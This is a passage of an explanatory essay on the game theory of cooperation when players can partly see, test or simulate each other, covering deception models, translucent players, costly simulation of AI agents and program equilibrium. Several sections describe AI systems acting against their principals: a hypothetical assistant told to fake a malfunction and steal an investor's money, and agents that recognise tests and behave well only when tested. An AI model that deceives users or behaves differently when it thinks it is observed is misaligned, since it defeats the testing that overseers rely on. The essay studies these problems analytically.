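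In the stable population, everyone has the lowest level of cunning, because the ability to deceive is wasted when nobody uses it. Deception is possible there but takes slightly too much effort to be worthwhile, so its absence doesn't show that people are incapable of it. If deception took less effort, no population would be stable. Heller and Mohlin guess that the population might then cycle between naive cooperators and a mixture of more and less cunning people who cooperate less.

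They also show how wasteful an arms race in cunning can be. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. Suppose that being cunning takes 1 point off a player's score and always works against a naive opponent, and that a still higher level takes off too much to be worthwhile. One stable population then consists almost entirely of cunning people. They each give up 1 point for an ability they can rarely use, since nearly everyone they meet has it too, so they average almost −1. The few naive people do no better because they lose nearly every game.

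The model so far assumes that people who aren't deceived see each other's preferences perfectly. In an extension, Heller and Mohlin assume instead that each person sees the other's type only with some probability, and otherwise learns nothing. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then unstable however much effort deception takes, even if people see each other's types 99 percent of the time. No other population is stable either.

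Heller and Mohlin set a stricter test than Gauthier, whose cooperators can prosper when recognition is only 75 percent accurate. He compares two dispositions in a population whose make-up is fixed, while they require cooperation to survive newcomers with any preferences at all. No population passes their test, and they suggest that a weaker definition of stability or a model of how populations change over time may be more useful here. Their result is still a good reason not to read Gauthier's condition as a forecast that cooperation will last.

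Gauthier's cooperators also care who they are dealing with, whereas the preferences in Heller and Mohlin's main model concern only what each player does. If preferences can also depend on the partner's type, almost any pattern of behaviour can last when deception is difficult, including inefficient ones, because people who punish anyone unlike them can sustain a bad custom as easily as a good one. If deception is easy, only Nash equilibria of the original game can last as a custom that everyone follows, which rules out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

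The deceivers in all these models are unrealistically powerful. A victim never learns to discount a good story, even if everyone who tells it turns out to be lying. Heller and Mohlin defend this by arguing that every liar tells a different story, so nobody hears the same one often enough to learn from it. They expect that if deception were weaker, cooperation would still be stable wherever it is stable under this assumption.

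### Having a disposition and acting on it

If recognition is accurate and mimics are rare, it is advantageous to be a cooperator. Gauthier also wanted to show that it is rational for a cooperator to cooperate when the time comes to act. Many philosophers think this is a separate question, and the difficulty is clearest when one person moves first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if each helped the other with the harvest. But the first farmer will have no reason to help his neighbour once his own corn is in. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests. If the neighbour could see that the first farmer was a cooperator, he would help. The first farmer would still do better, though, by not returning the help the next day.

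In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) argues that the farmer's disposition could be either of two things, neither of which gives Gauthier all he wants. It could be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes him help regardless of what he wants at the time. Acquiring such a mechanism was rational, but that does not make the help rational. Gauthier himself defines a rational act as the one that best satisfies a person's present preferences, and the farmer presently prefers to stay in bed. MacIntosh describes this as having "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally".

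Alternatively, the disposition could be a new preference. The farmer might come to care about keeping faith with people like himself. With the payoffs above, he would have to value this at more than 1/3 for cooperating to be worth more to him than the 1 he could get by cheating. Helping his neighbour would then be voluntary and rational, but he would no longer be constraining himself, because he would be doing what he most wanted. MacIntosh thinks this is the better reading of Gauthier, even though Gauthier repeatedly describes morality as a constraint on self-interest.

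MacIntosh objects to a defence Gauthier could give, that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt. Once the neighbour has helped, MacIntosh replies, the rational disposition for the farmer to adopt is that of a defector, so Gauthier would have to explain why the farmer can't switch. The neighbour needs the farmer to be unable to switch, which gives the farmer a reason to want a permanent disposition today, but he has no reason on that account to keep it tomorrow.

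I think the objection damages Gauthier's claim about rationality much more than his claim about who prospers. The neighbour only needs to predict what the farmer will do, and a compulsion and a sincere preference are equally good for that, provided they are visible and the farmer can't drop them quickly. Frank's model and Heller and Mohlin's both use preferences, and it is easy to explain why a person acts on a preference.

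Nigel Howard studied games in which players choose responses to each other's responses. He put these responses in a strict hierarchy, because otherwise one player might plan to copy the other while the other planned to do the opposite, and no pair of moves would satisfy both plans. He found an equilibrium two levels above the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players cooperate. One copies the other's move, and the other cooperates only with someone who copies. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why either player would expect the other to carry out such an intention if ignoring it gives a higher payoff. Peter Danielson's answer was to treat these rules as designs for agents. A computer program that follows such a rule can't reconsider it later, and other programs may be able to read some of its code.

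### When a change of plan may leak

People with no lasting disposition to cooperate can also have a reason to do so if they fear that others will notice a change of plan. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) gives the example of two large firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suppose a firm gains 1 by suing and loses 10 if the other sues it.

| | Second firm holds off | Second firm sues |
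|---|---|---|
| **First firm holds off** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| **First firm sues** | 1, −10 | −9, −9 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and opaque firms would both sue. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. If a firm thinks there is a chance ε of a leak, and that the other firm would respond to a leak by suing, then it expects to get 1 − 10ε by suing. That is less than zero if ε is above 10 percent, so a firm that expects the other to hold off will hold off too.

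Halpern and Pass suggest that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other. This would work only if each knew that the other was spying, and in 1921 Japan did not know that it was being spied on.

Halpern and Pass give each player beliefs about what the other players are doing, given what she intends to do, and separate beliefs about what they would do if she switched to something else. Her strategy s is rational if u(s, μ) ≥ u(s′, μ′) for every alternative s′, where μ is her belief about the others if she keeps to s and μ′ is her belief if she switches to s′. For an opaque player, μ′ always equals μ, so this becomes the ordinary definition of a best response.

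They then ask which strategies people might play if everyone is rational in this sense, everyone believes that the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, and so on. The possible strategies are those that survive repeated deletion of "minimax dominated" ones. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann gets 3 at best by cooperating and 1 at worst by defecting, so cooperation survives. She might cooperate because she believes that Bob will cooperate if she does and defect if she doesn't.

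Sometimes the procedure leaves only one answer. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 3. Both get the lower number, and whoever named the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 earns 1, while naming 2 or 3 earns at least 1.5, so neither player names 1. Once 1 is ruled out, naming 2 earns 2 and naming 3 earns at least 2.5. Both players therefore name 3, whatever they believe about how the other would react.

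In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the theory permits both cooperation and defection. It shows that a cooperator could be rational given suitable beliefs, but not how likely those beliefs are to be true. Kreps and Wilson saw a similar weakness in their own theory of reputation.

### A rule for how much visibility is enough

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, get more definite predictions by specifying what the players believe. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, where b is larger than c. A player who intends to cooperate thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switched to defecting, there is a probability α that the other would notice and defect too.

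If she cooperates, she expects βb − c. If she defects, she saves the cost, but the other cooperates with probability only β(1 − α), so she expects β(1 − α)b. The difference is αβb − c. She should therefore cooperate if the chance of detection, times the chance that the other cooperates, times the benefit, is more than the cost. If the product equals the cost, it makes no difference to her.

When the benefit is ten times the cost, αβ has to be above 0.1. A player who thinks others cooperate 60 percent of the time would then cooperate if she thought the chance of detection was at least 17 percent. When the benefit is only twice the cost, αβ has to be above 0.5, and she would have to think the chance was at least 83 percent. This fits the experiments that Capraro and Halpern cite, in which people cooperate more when the benefit is large compared with the cost. In one experiment with a ratio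 of ten to one, close to 80 percent cooperated.

The same reasoning explains why larger groups contribute more to a common pool. Suppose that each of N people has a dollar, and that every dollar in the pool pays 50 cents to everyone. Someone who keeps her dollar gains 50 cents. But each of the other N − 1 people may notice and withhold a dollar in response, and each dollar withheld costs her 50 cents. She should contribute if αβ(N − 1) is above 1. In a group of four, αβ has to be above 1/3, but in a group of 21 it only has to be above 1/20. In price competition, larger groups cooperate less, because a single firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole market. The more firms there are, the surer each has to be that all the others will keep their prices high. Experiments show both effects of group size.

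This is hard to apply to experiments, where the players usually sit at computers and never learn who their partners are. Nobody can notice a change of mind, so the true value of α is zero. Capraro and Halpern think that people bring their beliefs into the laboratory from everyday life, where others often do notice. They cite Thomas Gilovich and colleagues, who found that people overestimate how easily others can detect their lies and their disgust. Pictures of watching eyes also make people more generous and less likely to litter, perhaps because they feel more exposed.

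An experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky provides better evidence. When players knew what their partner had chosen, 90 percent of them defected. When they didn't know, only 63 percent did. This is puzzling if people cooperate out of generosity, since a player who knows that her partner has cooperated has at least as much reason to be generous. It makes sense if people think their partner might detect their choice, because a partner who has already chosen can't react to it. Shafir and Tversky had a different explanation, quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their own reasoning could influence someone else's, even when they know that it can't. Capraro and Halpern see their theory as a way to formalise this, but their theory involves a mistake about visibility, while quasi-magical thinking involves one about cause and effect.

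Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that all the patterns in these games also fit a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever is worst off. They think several causes are probably at work. *Translucent players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2019) extends the theory to people who worry that their social group, or God, may be watching. The extension handles cases that earlier models get wrong, such as those where a player has to choose between equality and efficiency, but it also gives the theorist another belief to adjust.

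The laboratory results are weak support for Gauthier in any case. His argument depends on how well people actually recognise each other, whereas α measures how visible they think they are. If people overrate their own visibility, they will cooperate more than their true chance of detection justifies. In a group of such people, each does well, getting b − c instead of nothing. But any one of them could earn c more by defecting once she realised that nobody can see her, so the group is vulnerable to the kind of newcomer that Heller and Mohlin describe.

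## An investor who can pay to simulate an agent

Translucent players get free but unreliable glimpses of each other. Simulating a computer program can give a more reliable view, but it takes time and money. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask when simulation is worth the expense and which side benefits.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings that earn no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. These are the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

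| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If there is any chance that Alice will trust the assistant, Bobble does better by having it defect. She expects this and walks out, so both get 0. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only one side is tempted to defect, because Alice would trust an assistant she knew would cooperate.

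Bobble therefore shares part of the source code. Alice can now pay a programmer 7 to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do. If it is going to cooperate, she trusts it and the payoffs are 18 and 25. If it is going to defect, she walks out and the payoffs are −7 and 0.

### How often Alice simulates

Alice can't simulate every time in equilibrium. Bobble would respond by always cooperating, and she could then save the fee by trusting Bobble without simulating. If she always did that, Bobble would defect. Both sides therefore have to use mixed strategies.

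Let d be the probability that the assistant defects. Alice averages 25(1 − d) − 100d from blind trust and 25(1 − d) − 7 from simulating. These are equal when 100d = 7, so d is 7/100.

Suppose Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating whether or not she simulates. Defecting gives it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, for an average of 150(1 − s). The two expected payoffs are equal when s is 5/6.

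In this equilibrium Alice averages 16.25 and Bobble 25, so both do better than when she walked out. Bobble earns as much as it would if she trusted it completely. Alice falls 8.75 short of 25, and payments to the programmer account for two-thirds of that shortfall. The rest comes from profits she misses when she catches a defector and from thefts, which happen about 1.2 percent of the time.

The old outcome is still possible. If the assistant defects at least 72 percent of the time, Alice does best to walk out without simulating, and then Bobble has no reason to change the assistant.

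### Why a lower fee does not mean more simulation

One might expect Alice to simulate more often if it took less money. In the equilibrium with simulation, she doesn't:

| Fee | Assistant defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 20 | 20% | 83% | 0 | 25 |

As in the chain-store game, each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs. Alice has to simulate just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If Bobble could steal 250 instead of 150, Alice would have to simulate 90 percent of the time. The fee affects only Alice's payoffs, so changing it changes how often Bobble defects but not how often Alice simulates, unless the fee is above 20, in which case she never simulates.

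Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the fee changes, the simulator's probabilities stay the same and the other player's change linearly, except at a finite number of fees where the equilibrium jumps. If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it, and Bobble would become a leader who commits to an action she is sure to see.

The defection rate also determines what the simulation is worth. If Alice knew in advance what the assistant would do, she would earn 25 in 93 percent of cases, or 23.25 on average. Without that knowledge, her best option is to trust blindly, which earns 16.25 on average. The difference, 7, is the value of the information and the gap between the two sides of the inequality in the first section. It equals the fee because Alice simulates only some of the time. She would always simulate if the information were worth more than the fee,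 and never if it were worth less.

Alice therefore does no better on average when she simulates Bobble than when she trusts it blindly. She still benefits from being able to simulate, because Bobble knows she might and so defects only 7 percent of the time.

### Who benefits in other games

The trust game is one of what Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games, where both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to an action. They prove that, except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, a low enough simulation fee always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

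In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the simulator. Suppose an agent picks a number from 1 to 10. If the simulator guesses it, the agent pays her 1, and otherwise she pays the agent 1. Without simulation, she loses 0.8 per round on average. If she can simulate the agent for 0.5, she always does so and wins every round, for a net gain of 0.5. The agent then loses 1 per round instead of gaining 0.8 on average, so it has a strong reason to keep its code secret.

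Simulation can also benefit only the agent. Here is a game in which the simulator chooses the row and her payoff comes first:

| | Agent plays L | Agent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator plays U** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agent gets 1 more from L than from R whatever the simulator does, so without simulation it plays L. The simulator responds with D, getting 2 while the agent gets 1. If she could see the agent's action, it would prefer to play R, because she would respond with U and it would get 2. With a simulation fee of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the agent plays R 95 percent of the time, while the simulator pays to simulate half the time and otherwise plays U. On average, she gets 0.95 and the agent gets 2. Like the buyer who signed a contract never to pay more than 10, the agent benefits because the other side can learn its response.

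The simulator can choose not to simulate, and the old equilibrium still exists, but she is no longer certain to get 2. Likewise, if someone paid Ann to simulate Bob before every crossing of the one-lane bridge, Bob would plan to go and Ann would always wait.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation will help in a given game is computationally hard in general. The problem is much easier when the simulation fee is low and no two payoffs are related by coincidence. Each player then uses at most two actions in any equilibrium, and a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

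### A partner with a password

Simulation can hurt both sides when cooperation depends on privacy. In another example from the same paper, Alice invites a partner to join a startup. If he accepts, each of them earns 100, and he puts his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Alice can then leave the account alone or make one guess at the password. If she guesses right, she ends up with 200 and he ends up with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail, which is worth −999 to her.

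There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a blind guess would almost certainly put her in jail. She doesn't try, he knows she won't, and both earn 100.

Now suppose Alice can pay 5 to simulate him, and can decide whether to do so after he accepts. She would learn the password and end up with 195 instead of 100, so she would simulate him. He expects this and turns her down, and both get 0. Alice would pay up to 100 to get rid of her ability to simulate him, if she could prove to him that it was gone.

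The timing of the payment makes a small difference. If Alice has to pay for the simulation before she knows whether the agent will accept, he can accept 5 percent of the time, which makes her indifferent about paying. She then averages 5 and he averages 0, far below the 100 each would get without simulation.

A high fee solves this problem, since Alice has no reason to pay more than 100 to steal 100. Kovařík and colleagues combine the startup with a guessing game to show that an intermediate fee can be best. After Alice agrees to deal with Bob, he secretly chooses either the startup, with its password, or a guessing game that she is almost certain to lose. If she loses, she pays him 150. If she simulates him, she wins the guessing game and he loses 150.

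Without simulation, Alice walks out because Bob would choose the guessing game. If simulation is free, Bob walks out because Alice would use it to steal his password. At a fee of 101, simulating just to steal the password isn't worthwhile for Alice, but the risk of the guessing game gives her a reason to simulate sometimes. In equilibrium, she simulates about a quarter of the time and Bob chooses the guessing game about once in 200 times. Alice averages roughly 99 and Bob roughly 71. Both benefit at any fee between 100 and 180.

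### Seeing only the probabilities

In the cases so far, simulation reveals exactly what the agent will do, including the result of any random draw. But an agent may get its random numbers from a physical device whose output no copy can reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns only the probability of each action the agent might take.

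Suppose Bob sends a robot to play Rock–Paper–Scissors for him. If the robot uses a device of this kind to pick each move with probability one third, Alice learns nothing useful by simulating it. But suppose Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Alice can then simulate the robot he sends and learn exactly what it will play.

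The sequel uses a slightly different trust game. Alice can lend Bob 100 or walk out. If she lends and his robot cooperates, each of them gains 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Simulating the robot costs her 2.

If Alice could learn the robot's exact action, the result would be much the same. Bob would send a defector 2 percent of the time, Alice would simulate 80 percent of the time, and their average payoffs would be 17.6 and 20.

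If Alice learns only the probabilities, cooperation breaks down. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, because Alice would still average 18.8 by trusting it. If he lowers the rate to 85 percent, her average falls to 2, just enough to cover the fee. But once she has simulated, she can't recover the fee, so she will trust any robot that gives her an average of at least 0. If q is the chance that the robot cooperates, she averages 20q − 100(1 − q), which is 0 when q = 100/120, or about 83.3 percent.

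Bob would therefore replace any robot that cooperates more than 83.3 percent of the time with one that cooperates exactly that often. If Alice simulates and finds this robot, she averages 0 from trusting it, before the fee. If she finds a worse one, she walks out and also gets 0. Either way she loses the fee, so she never simulates. The game is then the same as without simulation, and she walks out.

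Suppose the agent sees the simulator's move before acting and never picks a response when another would be better for both players. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in this case, learning the agent's probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both. The agent can treat the simulator as badly as possible after every move except the one it wants her to make. After that move, it gives her only what she could have guaranteed herself. The deceptive attacker in the section on guards held the guard to her maximin payoff in much the same way.

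### Trusting a little

Alice does better if she has a safer way to trust. Suppose she can register her business in a country with higher taxes but more secure banks. This partial trust gives each of them 10 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen.

Full trust gives her an average of 120q − 100, and partial trust gives her 35q − 25. They are equal when 85q = 75, so q is 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. (The paper has 88.3 percent, from a misprinted fraction.) Here is what happens if she simulates robots with different chances of cooperating:

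| Robot cooperates | Alice's average from full trust | Alice's average from partial trust | What she does | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 10 | Trusts fully | 20 |
| 95% | 14 | 8.25 | Trusts fully | 24 |
| 88.2% | 5.9 | 5.9 | Trusts fully (a tie) | 29.4 |
| 85% | 2 | 4.75 | Trusts partially | 12.25 |
| 71.4% | −14.3 | 0 | Trusts partially (a tie) | 14.3 |

Bob no longer wants to go down to 83.3 percent, because Alice would switch to partial trust at 88.2 percent and his average would fall by more than half. He stops at 88.2 percent, which leaves her with 5.9, more than the fee.

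If Bob always sent this robot, Alice would already know its probabilities and have no reason to simulate it. So in equilibrium, he instead sends a robot that always defects 8 percent of the time and this one the other 92 percent. Simulating saves Alice 25 when it stops her from partially trusting a defector, so it saves her 8 percent of 25 on average, which is 2, the same as the fee. She simulates 9 times in 29 and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, whereas both would get nothing if she walked out. By the same calculation, the arrangement works for any fee below about 4.8.

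Partial trust is useful only if it cuts the possible loss by a larger proportion than the possible gain. Alice's option halves her gain from cooperation but cuts her loss from defection by three-quarters. If she lent Bob half the money instead, she would gain 10 or lose 50, and she would still need an 83.3 percent chance of cooperation to break even on average. She could already get the same average by tossing a coin to decide whether to lend him the full amount.

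Learning only probabilities can also help when Alice and Bob have to agree on one of several projects that each require trust. If each prefers a different project, Bob can usually send his robot to her favourite and occasionally to his own, which gives her a reason to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues warn that this equilibrium is unstable. If Bob chose his own favourite too often, Alice would start to simulate every time, and he would then always choose it. She would no longer need to simulate, and both would eventually opt out.

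In the startup example, Alice is better off knowing less. If she learns only that her partner chose his password at random, she can't steal his money, so he can safely accept. Kovařík and colleagues use a similar game, built from passwords and partial trust, to prove that learning probabilities sometimes helps both players when learning exact actions does not.

### An investor with a firm policy

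Both papers assume that the simulator always plays a best response to what she finds. This assumption rules out empty threats, but it also causes cooperation to unravel in the second trust game.

Suppose Alice could commit to trusting only robots that always cooperate, and to walking out if she finds one that cooperates 99 percent of the time. Bob would gain nothing by sending a robot that defects occasionally, so he would choose between one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The equilibrium would be the same as when she could learn the robot's exact action, with averages of 17.6 and 20. The suspicious guard also benefited from a policy that was not always a best response.

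Alice would have difficulty making Bob believe that she would walk out, because once she has paid 2 and found that he cooperates 99 percent of the time, she gives up an average of 18.8 by leaving. An investor who deals with many agents might leave anyway to protect her reputation, as the chain store fights early entrants. An investor who deals with only one agent would need written rules or a program of her own to make the threat believable.

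### An agent that may recognise the test

The other main assumption is that the agent can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or at least can't react to being in one. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that this may be hard to ensure as situations become more complicated and AI agents more capable. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who test AI systems have to drop the assumption. Unless they allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically, the tests may not show how those systems will behave in use.

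In the first trust game, even a small chance that the assistant recognises a simulation can make simulating useless. Suppose Bobble, when it plans to defect, recognises a simulation with probability h and then behaves as if it were going to cooperate. Even if Alice simulates every time, Bobble averages 150h by defecting, compared with 25 by cooperating. If h is above 1/6, simulation cannot deter defection, however low the fee, and Alice walks out. If h is 10 percent, cooperation survives, but Alice has to simulate 93 percent of the time and her average payoff falls from 16.25 to about 15.3.

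One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real tasks. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider someone who wants to use an AI system whose goals may conflict with her own, and who can neither restrict its options nor punish it. She can test the system without letting it know whether a task is real or a test. Committing to a testing procedure screens the system, because one that misbehaves in a test reveals its goals. It also disciplines the system, which may behave well on the real task in case it is a test. With enough tests, she can make either effect as strong as she likes.

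*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses a similar problem as a benchmark for algorithms. The tester deploys the agent only if it behaves well in every test, a fixed rule that need not be a best response. A misaligned agent gets 0 if it fails a test. If it is deployed, it gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving. It can't remember earlier tests, so it has to misbehave with the same probability x every time.

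In the benchmark, the number of tests is random, up to a maximum. The arithmetic is simpler if the number is fixed at n. The agent then passes every test with probability (1 − x)ⁿ and averages 1 + 9x after deployment. It does best with x = (9 − n)/(9n + 9) if n is at most 9, and with x = 0 if n is larger.

| Tests | Agent misbehaves each time | Agent fails a test | Agent is deployed and misbehaves |
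|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 100% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 25% |
| 3 | 17% | 42% | 10% |
| 5 | 7% | 32% | 5% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the protection comes from screening when there are only a few tests, but with nine tests it all comes from discipline, and the tester never finds out that the agent had conflicting goals. This would be a problem if the agent later faced a task it knew was real.

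Chen and colleagues find that screening still works if the agent gets some clues about whether it is in a test, or if the tester can't commit to a procedure in advance. This is compatible with the failure of Alice's simulations when h is above 1/6, because Chen and colleagues take the mix of good and bad systems as given, so a test is useful if it catches some of the bad ones. In Alice's case, Bobble chooses what its assistant will do, and above that threshold simulation no longer deters Bobble from choosing a defector.

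Simulation may fail in simpler ways too. Bobble could give Alice fake source code, or change the assistant after she simulates it. Her copy could also be imperfect, just as the signals a follower can buy about a leader's move are noisy.

People who deal with each other repeatedly can also save on checking by doing it only some of the time. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) studies repeated games in which monitoring a partner is costly, and gives simulating an AI agent's source code as one example. It examines which strategies spread through a population, rather than calculating an equilibrium for two players. In a wide range of social dilemmas, a habit of not always checking evolves and increases cooperation. The habit helps least in games where cooperating is already the best response to a partner who cooperates.

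## Programs that see only part of each other

In the last section, Alice could inspect the assistant's code, but the assistant could not inspect hers. If both sides send programs to act for them, each program can receive information about the other. Computer scientists call a Nash equilibrium of this kind of program game a **program equilibrium**. Much of their work assumes that each program can read all of the other's code.

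### Reading all of the code

Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004, used a simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the first section's payoffs, Ann and Bob each get 3 if they both submit it. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Its weakness is that it also defects against an equally cooperative program whose author named a variable differently.

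Later programs respond to what the opponent would do, regardless of how its code is written. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates how the opponent would play against it and does the same. Two copies always cooperate, because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright and every level above copies it. Without the random element, they would simulate each other forever. If ε is 1 percent, the chain of simulations averages about 100 steps, and a program that always defects gets an average payoff of only 1.04 against it.

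Another approach, used by DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), is to search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate. Nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough. This isn't obvious, since each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. A proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy would make it cooperate, so such a proof exists.

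*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Each program is the other with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, and swapping the words throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because no opponent can exploit it.

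### Seeing only a class of strategies

Players cannot fully see each other's strategies if they can respond to them in any way they like. Wärneryd (2009) shows this in *Observable Strategies*. Let a strategy be a rule that gives an action for each strategy the opponent might have, and suppose someone lists all of them. We can then write a new rule whose action against each strategy on the list differs from the action that strategy gives against itself. The new rule differs from every rule on the list, so the list was incomplete. Program games avoid the problem by allowing only rules that can be written as programs.

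Wärneryd's own solution is to let each player see only which of two classes the other's strategy belongs to. A strategy then needs just two instructions, one for each class of opponent:

| Strategy | Against class 1 | Against class 2 | Its own class |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc | Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 |
| cd | Cooperate | Defect | 1 |
| dc | Defect | Cooperate | 2 |
| dd | Defect | Defect | 2 |

If Ann and Bob both play cd, they cooperate and get 3 each. Ann gains nothing by switching to cc, which Bob can't tell apart from cd. If she switches to dc or dd, he sees that she is in class 2 and defects, so she gets at most 1. Players therefore only need to know whether the other would cooperate with a cooperator, not whether the other's strategy is an exact copy of their own.

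Wärneryd thinks the model fits contracts and other observable commitments better than human faces. Like Heller and Mohlin, he expects mimics to undermine any visible mark of a cooperator.

### Seeing one number

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study programs that see only a single number measuring how different they are from each other. A mediator might supply this number, or the programs might see that they come from the same code base.

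In their main example, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that. The report is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. This is what happens if Bob's threshold is 1 and Ann lowers hers:

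| Ann's threshold | Ann cooperates | Bob cooperates | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 80% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

If Ann lowers her threshold from 1 to 0.9, she defects 20 percent of the time, which gains her 0.2. But the gap also makes Bob defect 10 percent of the time, which loses her 0.3. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium. The same is true whenever the other player's cooperation is worth at least twice what a player gains by defecting.

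Other equilibria include one where both always defect and one where both set a threshold of 0.5 and cooperate half the time. In all of them, Ann and Bob cooperate equally often, so neither can hold out for a lopsided deal. This is partly because the measure is natural. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a freely chosen measure, even one that is always 0 or 1, can support any outcome, including a lopsided one, that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other could force on them.

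Programs may still have trouble finding the cooperative equilibria. When two randomly initialized machine-learning programs learned to respond to each other, they generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation after first learning to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave similarity scores to nine large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Without a score, all but one defected essentially every time in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six defected at 0 percent similarity and cooperated fully above a threshold somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o chose roughly at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity but not at all at 100 percent.

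This cooperation has a different basis from Ann and Bob's. In these tests, the score was just a number in the prompt, so switching to defecting would not have changed the score. Three of the models cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Many of the models reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice.

Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept in which a player who changes strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b. With the first section's payoffs, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects b + 5(1 − b), so cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/2. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 3b, so defection is stable only if b is at most 1/3. Although no information leaks here, the arithmetic is the same as for a leak between translucent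 firms.

### Seeing a blurred picture of the opponent

In Duclaux and colleagues' model, both players choose from the same known library of programs. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. This belief assigns each program in the library a probability of being the opponent. A **transparency map** determines which belief each program produces in the other. The map can provide anything from no information, when every program produces the same belief, to perfect information, when every program produces a belief that is certain and correct.

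Each program also needs a rule for acting when it is unsure which program it faces. For each program in the library, it works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that program. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its **caution threshold**.

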